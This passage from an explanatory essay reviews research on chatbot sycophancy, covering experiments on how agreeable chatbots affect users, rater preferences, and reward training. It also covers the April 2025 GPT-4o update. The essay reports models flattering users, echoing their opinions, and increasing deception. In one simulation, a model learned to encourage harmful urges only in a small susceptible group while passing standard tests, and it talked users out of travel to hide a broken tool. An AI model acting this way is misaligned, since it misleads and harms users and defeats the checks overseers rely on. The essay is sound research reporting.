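People clearly can choose chatbots that share their politics, and some of Grok's users on X may already be doing so. There is much less evidence that this is common among users in general. Many people rely on one assistant for tasks unrelated to politics, which gives them a reason to keep using it even if they dislike its slant.

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who usually votes Republican but avoids candidates from Trump's movement. He spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT, which he also uses for meal planning and job hunting. He told it his principles, including his left-leaning views on immigration, so it could compare the candidates by his standards.

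People who use the same chatbot can therefore still get different answers. Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) describes an experiment during Japan's February 2026 election in which policy views largely determined which party chatbots recommended. All five models recommended the Japanese Communist Party when given left-leaning views. Matching a party to a voter's stated views is a legitimate service and isn't in itself mirroring. But if a general chatbot also adapts its account of the facts to users' views, they have less need to look for a partisan one.

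People may also end up with a like-minded chatbot without choosing it. Grok is built into X, Meta AI into Facebook and Instagram, and Truth Search into Truth Social. Someone who joins Truth Social for its politics also gets its chatbot, without having to compare it with others. Researchers who only asked which chatbots Republicans and Democrats use would mistake this for a political choice of chatbot. To distinguish the two, they would have to ask people why they started using each chatbot and which one they use for political questions, then track whether they switch when that chatbot's slant changes.

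## Experiments on whether people want agreement and what it does to them

Experimenters can randomly assign people to more or less agreeable versions of the same chatbot to separate a liking for agreement from other reasons for choosing a chatbot. Several teams have done this since 2025, and their results appear to conflict. Some found that people prefer an agreeable chatbot and leave the conversation more sure of themselves. The broadest test found that an agreeable chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings, and that people slightly disliked a more agreeable one.

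### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues published their study of personal advice in *Science* in 2026. Their 2025 preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, describes two of the experiments in detail. Stanford University's summary of the published version, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), likewise reports that users became more convinced that they were right and still preferred the agreeable chatbot.

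The team first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done. On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's actions in 39% of the answers that took a clear side. The preprint says the models did so 47% more, and its chart shows this as a difference from the human rate, so the models' rate was apparently about 86%. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* says the models were 49% "more likely" than a human to affirm the user, which sounds like a much smaller gap.

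In the first experiment, 804 people each read one of four disputes from the same Reddit forum that Jain and colleagues used. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o's answers had supported the writer. Participants imagined themselves as the writer and read an AI answer that either defended or faulted the writer's actions.

In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after the agreeable version than after the critical one.

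| Outcome | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right they felt | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

Repairing the conflict meant apologizing, doing something to make things better, or changing one's own behaviour. The 10% drop was about half a point on a seven-point scale, from roughly 4.9 to 4.4, so most people who had talked to the agreeable version were still fairly willing to make amends. The researchers measured intentions just after the chat and didn't follow up to see who apologized. They also found that the agreeable version mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often, which is a plausible reason for the drop.

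The main weakness is that neither experiment had a neutral chatbot or a group without one, so it's unclear how much of each gap comes from agreement and how much from condemnation. The researchers also chose ambiguous conflicts for the live chats, and a chatbot that calls someone's behaviour morally unacceptable in an ambiguous case may deserve its lower ratings.

In a later experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, including Cheng and Lee, 1,099 people talked to either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot about conflict. After one conversation, users of the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person in the conflict no more than users of the neutral one did, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective. This suggests that the critical chatbot produced part of the difference in the earlier experiment. It doesn't overturn the earlier result, because blame and perspective-taking aren't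 the same as willingness to apologize.

Participants who read a warm, casual answer felt no more in the right than those who read a machine-like one with the same content. The Decoder describes a further experiment in which the researchers told people that an answer came from either a human or an AI. People who were told it came from an AI were still influenced by it.

### Political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested agreement on politics directly. They ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a disagreeable one had the opposite effect on both. People enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots more and chose them over the disagreeable ones. They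 also came away with a higher opinion of themselves, rating themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. (PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* noted that the work had not yet gone through peer review.)

Conlon and Schwardmann, who review the experiments, report that standard models had no effect on political attitudes, which limits what the experiments show about ordinary products. Attitudes shifted only with models that the experimenters had explicitly made sycophantic or the reverse, and then only some of the time.

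Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Similarly, people in the advice experiments called the agreeable chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the critical one. Gentzkow and Shapiro's reputation model predicts this, so some people may pick an agreeable chatbot because they want good information.

But Rathje and colleagues also found that validation explained how much people enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots, so the pleasure of agreement seems to play a part. The one-sided facts made people's views more extreme and more certain. If these effects do have separate causes, a company could give users both sides of the evidence and keep most of what they enjoy.

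People also seem to care more about whether a chatbot agrees with them than about which party it claims to belong to. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot built on GPT-4.1. The researchers randomly varied the chatbot's party and whether it agreed with the participant. People were most satisfied with a chatbot that shared their party and agreed with them. The table shows how much lower satisfaction was in the other groups, on a five-point scale.

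| Chatbot | It agreed | It disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Same party as the participant | Highest satisfaction | −0.80 |
| Other party | −0.28 | −0.71 |

Democrats were therefore happier, on average, with a Republican chatbot that agreed with them than with a Democratic one that didn't. If people choose chatbots the same way, an assistant that adapts to each user's opinions could be more popular than one that openly supports the user's party.

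Compared with the group that heard agreement from their own side, no other group's positions became detectably more or less extreme. This seems at odds with Rathje and colleagues' results. Part of the reason may be that Kim and colleagues asked people how far they agreed with a summary of their own statement. Most presumably agreed strongly at the start, so they had little room to move further after hearing agreement. That doesn't explain why people who heard disagreement didn't become less extreme, although the conversations were civil and lasted at most four exchanges. Some conversations did change how people felt about the two parties, but most of these effects had disappeared when the researchers asked again at least four weeks later.

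Evidence from outside the laboratory is suggestive but indirect. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, analysed millions of comments on Reddit's largest political forum. After ChatGPT's release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments became more conservative. The average shift would move a typical user into the most extreme 30% of their own side. Hostility and toxicity fell over the same period.

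Comments that looked AI-assisted tended to echo the post they answered. This strengthened agreement between people on the same side and softened replies to the other side, but the first effect was larger. The researchers couldn't identify AI-written comments with certainty, so they relied on signs such as length and predictable wording. They also measured what people posted, which may differ from what those people believed, since someone who lets ChatGPT draft a reply can post a more partisan comment without becoming more partisan.

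### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether an ordinary chatbot distorts decisions compared with having no chatbot. They recruited 1,510 American adults in March 2026 and gave each ten tasks from a set of 30. In one task, participants decided how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Others involved investing in a fund, forecasting a company's earnings and rating a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. The tasks came from other economists' research, so Conlon and Schwardmann couldn't choose ones that suited a particular answer.

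Each task had four steps:

1. The participant read about the decision and said which way she was leaning, for instance toward sending "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount".
2. The experiment randomly gave her no chatbot, an ordinary chatbot, or one with an extra instruction to help her feel confident in her leaning. Everyone experienced all three across the ten tasks.
3. If she had a chatbot, they talked for between two and a half and four minutes. A ready-made opening message, which she could edit, told the chatbot her leaning.
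4. She made her final decision, in most tasks with real money at stake.

To measure sycophancy, the researchers listed 201 considerations that favoured one choice or the other and had Claude Sonnet 4 record which came up in each conversation. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it supported the participant's leaning, and on average 62% of the considerations it raised were supportive. For the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was 59 points and the average supportive share was 77%.

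The researchers then compared people who had leaned in opposite directions. Call the two leanings "up" and "down", and let $\bar{y}$ be a group's average final choice. The effect of a chatbot on polarization is

$$\Delta = \left(\bar{y}_{\text{up}} - \bar{y}_{\text{down}}\right)_{\text{chatbot}} - \left(\bar{y}_{\text{up}} - \bar{y}_{\text{down}}\right)_{\text{no chatbot}}$$

A positive $\Delta$ means the chatbot drove the groups further apart, and a negative one means it brought them closer. The table gives the results in standard deviations.

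| Change compared with no chatbot | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Choices of people leaning up | −0.113 | −0.012 |
| Choices of people leaning down | +0.103 | +0.021 |
| Gap between the groups ($\Delta$) | −0.216 | −0.033 |

Without a chatbot, the groups ended about one standard deviation apart, so the ordinary chatbot closed roughly a fifth of the gap. The more sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect on the gap. Based on the paper's standard error, its true effect probably lies between −0.10 and +0.04, so any polarizing effect is probably very small on average.

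The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks. The clearest exception was a question about how much to pay for two bags of coffee, where the gap widened, but only marginally significantly (p = 0.054). With 30 tasks, chance alone would produce one or two exceptions like that. The researchers found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, or between tasks with a correct answer and matters of taste.

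Few experts predicted this result. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. Most of them (84.7%) correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic, but 82.3% also expected a sycophantic chatbot to push the groups apart.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Three of the tasks offered only two options, so a random change of mind on those tasks could only move a person toward the other group. When the researchers used participants' certainty about the best option instead of their choices on these tasks, the overall narrowing fell to 0.134 standard deviations. Random changes can't explain the whole result, though, because the ordinary chatbot also made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on tasks with a correct answer.

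### How an agreeable chatbot can change a decision

One participant was leaning toward signing up for many paid counting jobs. The ordinary chatbot told him that committing to more could increase his earnings, then warned that repetitive work can feel longer than people expect. This answer is sycophantic in that it starts from his preference and supports it. But he had presumably already thought of the money, so the warning may have been the only new information.

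Simple arithmetic on the averages gives a rough idea of how much more the unwelcome points counted. Suppose each supporting consideration pushes a decision one unit toward the person's leaning, and each opposing one pushes it $k$ units away. If a share $s$ of the considerations are supportive, the average push per consideration is

$$s - (1-s)\,k$$

The more sycophantic chatbot had $s = 0.77$ and almost no overall effect, which implies that $k$ is about 3.4. With that value, the ordinary chatbot's 62% gives a push of about −0.67, well away from the person's leaning. An opposing consideration would then have moved people more than three times as far as a supporting one. (This assumes that considerations simply add up and that tone has no effect.)

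The variation between tasks fits this account. In tasks where the share of supporting considerations was 10 percentage points higher, the chatbot narrowed the gap by about 0.11 standard deviations less. If that relationship continued in a straight line, a chatbot that raised only supporting considerations would widen the gap by about 0.2 standard deviations, so the average narrowing depends on the chatbot also raising opposing ones.

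Flattery seems to influence people much less than the choice of facts does. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the share of supporting considerations was the best predictor of a chatbot's effect on decisions, and flattering language was the worst. Rathje and colleagues traced the changes in political attitudes to one-sided facts. In the advice experiments, a warm tone made no difference to how right people felt. Removing compliments from an assistant's answers might therefore leave most of its influence on people's opinions in place. Ruth would no longer be told that her question was good, but she would still read about the thin margins of small restaurants first.

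Worryingly, the more sycophantic chatbot made people surer of their decisions than the ordinary chatbot did but reduced their errors less, although the difference in errors wasn't significant in every analysis. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* predicts a similar pattern, in which people grow more confident without getting closer to the truth.

### Why the experiments disagree

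The studies look less contradictory once their comparisons stand side by side.

| Study | Subject | The agreeable chatbot's rival | Result for the agreeable chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | A chatbot that condemned the user | Users felt more in the right |
| Rathje and colleagues | Four political topics | A chatbot that disagreed | Users' views were more extreme and certain |
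| Kim and colleagues | A political issue the user chose | A chatbot that disagreed | No difference in users' own positions |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal topics over three weeks | A neutral chatbot | No difference in certainty |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | 30 decisions | No chatbot | Opposed groups moved closer |

An agreeable chatbot can leave people with more extreme views than a chatbot that argues with them would, but less extreme views than if they had talked to no chatbot at all. Suppose Ruth is 60% sure that a higher minimum wage would cost jobs. An agreeable chatbot mentions a study she hadn't heard of, and she drops to 57%. A chatbot that argued against her would have taken her to 45%. An experiment would correctly find that the agreeable chatbot left her 12 points surer if it was compared with the arguing chatbot, or 3 points less sure if it was compared with no chatbot.

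The right comparison depends on the question. A company deciding whether to make its assistant more critical needs to compare an assistant that agrees with one that criticizes. To find out whether people would be better off without the assistant, it needs a comparison group with no assistant.

The experiments also differed in how sycophantic their chatbots were. Explicitly sycophantic models shifted political attitudes where standard ones had no effect, and Conlon and Schwardmann's extra instruction cancelled most of the benefit of their ordinary chatbot. Exaggerated flattery doesn't explain the results on personal conflicts as easily, because the unusual version in Cheng and colleagues' experiment was the critical one. They checked that their agreeable version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

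Few people have firm opinions about how many counting jobs to take on, so a chatbot can easily raise a point they've missed. Ruth, by contrast, has argued about the minimum wage for years and may have already heard and dismissed most of the opposing points. Her view is also tied to her livelihood and perhaps to her friends. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could do more harm on topics that involve people's identity. But standard models had no effect on four polarized political topics, which suggests that a political subject isn't enough by itself to make an ordinary chatbot polarizing.

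Conlon and Schwardmann's result is the best guide to a single conversation with an ordinary chatbot that has no stored profile. It comes from many tasks that they did not select for the purpose, and it includes people who had no chatbot. It doesn't apply to a chatbot that leaves out the other side, such as one following Ruth's standing instruction.

### Whether people want more agreement than they get

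The same experiment tested whether users would reward a company for making its chatbot more agreeable. After each conversation, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it was, then said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later task. They didn't know which version they had used. Half the conversations ran on GPT-4o and half on the newer GPT-5.2, so the researchers could compare the effect of extra sycophancy with the effect of a better model.

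| Outcome | More sycophantic instead of ordinary | GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (scale of 1 to 5) | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment (scale of 1 to 5) | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Share who wanted the same chatbot again | −1.5 points | +5.3 points |

On average, 65% of participants wanted the same chatbot again. Extra sycophancy lowered that share by only 1.5 points, a fall that is significant only by a lenient standard (p < 0.10). The result gives companies no reason to add flattery, but adding it would drive away few users. Participants cared considerably more about the model's quality.

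Unlike most questions about preference, this choice could have consequences, because the researchers carried out one choice for a randomly selected 1% of participants. In the advice experiments, people only said how likely they were to use a chatbot again, so they risked nothing by being polite. But a 1% chance of getting the chosen chatbot for one short conversation is still a weak incentive. The difference between stated and incentivized preferences therefore probably explains less of the conflict between the findings than the difference in the options. People chose between agreement and condemnation in one case, and between a good deal of agreement and even more in the other.

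Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people briefly discuss a personal situation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, all unlabelled and in random order. Asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, well above the 33% expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

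People seem to like some agreement, at least on personal matters. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to users' "bliss point", the level of validation they like best. Their data are consistent with this but don't establish it, because they tested only two levels of sycophancy. Participants preferred 62% supporting considerations over 77%. If satisfaction peaks at some share and falls off equally on either side, the peak must be below the midpoint of those two figures, about 70%. It could be at 62% or at 50%, and 50% would mean that users would like an even-handed chatbot better than the ones they have. Testing a less sycophantic version would settle the matter.

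The choice between three chatbots suggests that people's preferred level of agreement is above neutral for personal advice, though it may well be lower for a tax estimate. Participants may also have disliked something other than agreement, since the more sycophantic chatbot gave them fewer opposing points and so less information. Their ratings of its usefulness fell about twice as far as their ratings of its enjoyability.

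Even if companies have found the level of agreement that suits the average user, many people want a different level. More than four in ten of the people who tried all three chatbots chose the neutral or the challenging one. An assistant with memory could learn how much agreement each person likes, and Ruth might then get far more than the average user. The finding that users on the whole don't want extra sycophancy does little to rule this out.

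The evidence on supply has a similar gap. All 54 other models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested gave more supporting than opposing considerations, but about 65% were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. The models show a slight upward trend in sycophancy since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant (p = 0.136). At that rate, models would take about ten years to become as one-sided as the experiment's more sycophantic chatbot.

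The level could be steady because companies had already found the amount of agreement that users like best, because agreement is a side effect of training that companies haven't managed to remove, or because fear of bad publicity kept them from going further. The measure covers only first replies to 60 messages about the experimental tasks. The grader found no considerations on either side in about a quarter of those replies, which the researchers counted as evenly balanced.

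Conlon and Schwardmann also found no sign that people turn to AI where it does the most harm. Participants were more interested in a chatbot's help with complex tasks and tasks that had a correct answer, and less interested in help with moral ones. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first leanings than others did, the opposite of what one would expect if they were especially easy to flatter. But participants could only say which of the experiment's tasks they wanted help with, and outside the experiment many people ask chatbots about quarrels with their partners.

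### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

All of these preferences come from short conversations, and over time people might tire of agreement or grow attached to it. The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues found some evidence of attachment. Users of the sycophantic chatbot ended up no more certain than users of the neutral one, but the way the chatbot compared with the people in their lives did change.

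The researchers had first asked people what they want from friends and family and from an AI. Participants valued understanding and reassurance about their strengths much more from friends and family, but valued practical advice about equally from both. In a separate test with 391 people, the sycophantic chatbot scored about the same as the neutral one on practical advice but higher on understanding and reassurance, the qualities people had valued more from friends and family.

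Over the three weeks, participants rated how inclined they were to seek advice from their chatbot and from people close to them. The preference for people was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, among users of the sycophantic version than among users of the neutral one. This difference between the groups appeared early and lasted. Users of the neutral version felt better understood by other people than by their chatbot, by 0.56 points. Among users of the sycophantic version, the difference was 0.13 points.

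Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also somewhat less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 points compared with 5.70). The researchers link this to the smaller gap between how understood users felt by friends and by the chatbot, and suggest that friends seem less satisfying when a chatbot comes close to matching them. That explanation is plausible but tentative, because the researchers planned the satisfaction measure as exploratory and couldn't randomly assign how understood people felt.

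Attachment matters to opinion-mirroring because it may affect how many sessions a user has, and the result in the ten-session example depends on that number. A user who prefers an agreeable assistant may bring it questions she would otherwise have taken to a sceptical relative, and so hear fewer opposing points even if each conversation affects her very little. The experiment doesn't show how often people would return by choice, because the researchers scheduled the sessions and paid a $10 bonus to those who finished all twelve.

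None of these experiments used a chatbot with months of memory about the participant. In most, participants had a single conversation on each topic, and the three-week study erased the chat history between conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues expect that stored memories could make people feel understood with very little effort, even without open flattery.

Memory could also make agreement harder to discount. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the opening message showed which way the participant was leaning, so she had an obvious reason to suspect that the chatbot's support was a response to her own words. When Ruth's assistant draws on a note from the spring and she hasn't mentioned her opinion that day, the same support can look like an independent judgment.

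## What training signals reward and what companies have done

Whether an assistant uses Ruth's note to support her opinion depends partly on what its maker rewarded in training. User satisfaction can influence this at several stages. Preference data shapes the reward used to train the model. The company then runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small, randomly chosen share of users and comparing it with the old one, and uses the results to decide whether to release it. Users' preference for agreement can therefore affect the model twice, first through their ratings of single answers and again through the number of testers who come back.

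### What raters prefer

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence that ratings reward sycophancy. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. The researchers then fitted the formula that links a reward model's scores to people's choices, replacing the gap between the two scores with $\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$, where $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much raters care about that feature.

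Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. People were also more likely to choose truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, so an answer that matched the user's views would beat an otherwise equal one at most about 56% of the time.

Training can magnify a small preference. If the penalty for drifting from the original model has weight $\beta$, the ideal solution multiplies the original odds of one answer over another by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, where $\delta$ is the difference between their rewards. A 56% win rate corresponds to a $\delta$ of 0.24. If $\beta$ is 0.1 (an invented value), the odds of the agreeable answer rise elevenfold, and a model that agreed 30% of the time before training would agree about 83% of the time afterward.

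Training magnifies a preference for truth in the same way. If a correct answer earns 0.30 points more than a mistaken one, an agreeable but mistaken answer scores 0.06 points below a correct one, and training cuts its odds by 45%. The result depends on which preference is stronger when the two conflict, and an average over all conversations doesn't show that.

When Sharma and colleagues selected answers more strongly for a high score from the preference model behind Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. The same model selected more truthful answers when they prompted it to look for them, so the answers it ordinarily selected were somewhat less accurate than they could have been.

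In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta studied the cases where the two preferences conflict. They used HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (votes by users of a public website who compare two models' answers) and Community Alignment (choices among four answers by annotators in five countries). A language model labelled the validity of each user's claim and scored every answer from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation).

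The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
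| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unsupported, about the user | Too few cases | Too few cases | −7.7 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. They describe this as evidence against the simple account in which raters teach models to flatter. But their overall numbers are close to the earlier ones. Excluding the many comparisons in which both answers were equally agreeable, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. The measures aren't identical, because the 56% figure holds other features constant. The main difference between the two papers is how they interpret a preference of this size.

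The Meta paper's conclusion fits Community Alignment best and Chatbot Arena worst. The largest gap in the table, 23.4 points, is for moral claims that the grader judged invalid, where agreement does the most damage. That figure may be imprecise, because the paper includes any group with more than 100 comparisons, and a group of that size would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Still, the gap in Chatbot Arena was also roughly twice as large in high-stakes conversations as in low-stakes ones (16.3 versus 7.8 points), while in HH-RLHF it was smaller (2.9 versus 12.5).

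One possible reason is that Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own messages. A crowdworker asked to imagine having written a message has less reason to mind when an answer criticises it. If that's right, ratings from a product's own users will favour agreement more than ratings from paid staff do. Voters may also have thought the agreeable answer was better informed, as the reputation model predicts.

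Meta sells an assistant and trains models on human preferences, so a finding that those preferences aren't to blame for sycophancy is convenient for it. The paper does report the unfavorable Chatbot Arena result, and its code is public. Most of Sharma and colleagues worked at Anthropic, which also sells an assistant, and their conclusion about Anthropic's own data was less favorable to the company. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on any of the three datasets, so their results don't show how much sycophancy each would produce.

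### When a language model does the rating

Some training replaces human raters with a language model that scores answers against a set of written criteria, called a rubric. In a second study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-meant rubrics accidentally reward agreement. They started with 3,602 values from an existing catalogue of real conversations with AI and picked 20 that seemed likely to make the scoring model favour sycophancy, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony.

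Claude Opus wrote the rubrics from instructions that did not mention sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric penalized answers that "challenge the user's position". The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had an opposite rubric that played it down.

The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, for 1,000 steps with each rubric. At each step the model writes several answers to one prompt, and the judge gives answer $i$ a score $r_i$. The training signal is

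$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Dividing by the standard deviation (plus a tiny constant to avoid division by zero) has the side effect of making small score gaps count as much as large ones. If two answers score 7.1 and two score 7.0, their signals are +1 and −1, the same as if they had scored 9 and 5. So when the answers are otherwise equally good, even a slight preference for agreement in the judge produces as strong a signal as a large one would.

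After training, models with the supportive rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of cases, compared with 36.93% for those with the opposite rubrics, a gap of 2.95 points. The rate was higher with the supportive rubrics for all 20 values, and the gap was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The overall gap grew from 0.34 points after ten steps to 1.66 after 500 and was still growing when training stopped.

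A company deciding whether to add a supportive rubric would learn more from the comparison with a neutral judge, which produced a rate of 37.89%. The supportive rubrics raised that by only 2 percentage points. The researchers had also chosen the values to find an effect, and when they tried 20 random values, the gaps went in both directions. This is good evidence that a kindly worded rubric can teach a model to agree too much, but it doesn't show how often companies' own rubrics do so.

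### Training directly on users' reactions

A model usually has no information about the individual paid raters who judge its responses, so it can learn only what pleases raters in general. When a product's users rate responses, their messages and any stored memories give the model information about who is rating it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

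The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had other language models play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model toward the answers the simulated users liked best and away from those they liked least. One set of users asked political questions that hinted at their opinions. The model often agreed with them from the start, and by the end of training it strongly endorsed even extreme views.

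In another setting, users talked to the model as if to a therapist about urges such as taking drugs. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a few rewarded encouragement to act on the urge. Even when those few were only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else sound advice. Training favours this because a model gets more reward by treating the two groups differently than by treating them alike.

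Such behaviour would be hard to detect. On standard sycophancy tests, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original. A test that averages over users will barely show harm to 2% of them, but 2% of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025 would be 10 million.

Two obvious fixes worked badly. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into the training data, up to three quarters of the total. Test scores improved, but the harmful behaviour persisted. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In a setting where the booking tool was broken, this filtering stopped the assistant from lying that it had booked a trip, but the assistant learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

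The simulation made susceptible users easier to identify because their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, though the effect survived when the researchers removed that hint. No real people took part. Williams and colleagues also suggest that users could unintentionally train a model to behave harmfully only toward people with their profile, for instance through a memory feature. They didn't test this, but it is the most direct link proposed between memory and training on user satisfaction.

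In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two models write rival sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts, and 20 simulated people picked the one they preferred. The researchers trained the models on the winning texts and then checked whether the models' writing had become less honest.

Deception usually increased after training, but the rates remained low. In the best-known result, disinformation in one model's social media posts rose 188.6%, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. The other model's disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although its tables give those figures for two different training methods.

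El and Zou did one check with real people, who preferred the trained model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). So a model can learn from simulated customers how to please real ones. But the study supports the general worry about rewarding popularity more than any prediction about chat assistants. An assistant deals with one person for months, whereas an advertisement addresses many strangers once, and nobody in these simulations could find out later that a claim was false.

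### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months after Williams and colleagues published their simulation, OpenAI provided a real case. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory, fresher data and an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

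An example with invented numbers illustrates how this can happen. Suppose that an over-agreeable answer scores 0.3 points worse than a frank one on the primary signal but 0.5 points better on users' ratings. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the agreeable answer's advantage is

$$0.8 \times (-0.3) + 0.2 \times 0.5 = -0.14$$

and training favours frankness. If they make up 40%, the advantage is

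$$0.6 \times (-0.3) + 0.4 \times 0.5 = +0.02$$

and training favours flattery. The users' taste is the same in both cases. A moderate change in the weights was enough to reverse the direction of training.

OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. None of the deployment tests measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company were already working on mirroring and emotional reliance. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. It later said this was the wrong call.

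*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a fuller account, based on The New York Times' interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. The version that won the A/B tests, called HH internally, got better ratings and brought more people back daily, according to four employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH validated users too readily and did too much to keep them talking. Staff set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy, but the company gave more weight to the metrics.

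This is the clearest known case in which pursuing user satisfaction made a deployed assistant more sycophantic. It is weaker evidence that users want sycophancy. HH differed from the old version in many ways, and testers may have come back because it was better at science or coding. The A/B test compared whole versions, so it can't show which differences they liked. That may be why its result seems to conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which only the level of sycophancy changed and people slightly preferred less of it.

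The public reaction doesn't settle the matter either, because the people who complain loudest online aren't a random sample of users. Testers may also have enjoyed flattery for a few days that would have annoyed them after a month. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, OpenAI called that version more balanced. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, this version, known as GG, was also among those that Sam Altman had called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because reverting to an older version would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

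OpenAI says that a chatbot's memory of a user makes the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy. The company gives no figures and doesn't describe a test, so readers can't tell whether the average effect was small or nobody had looked for one.

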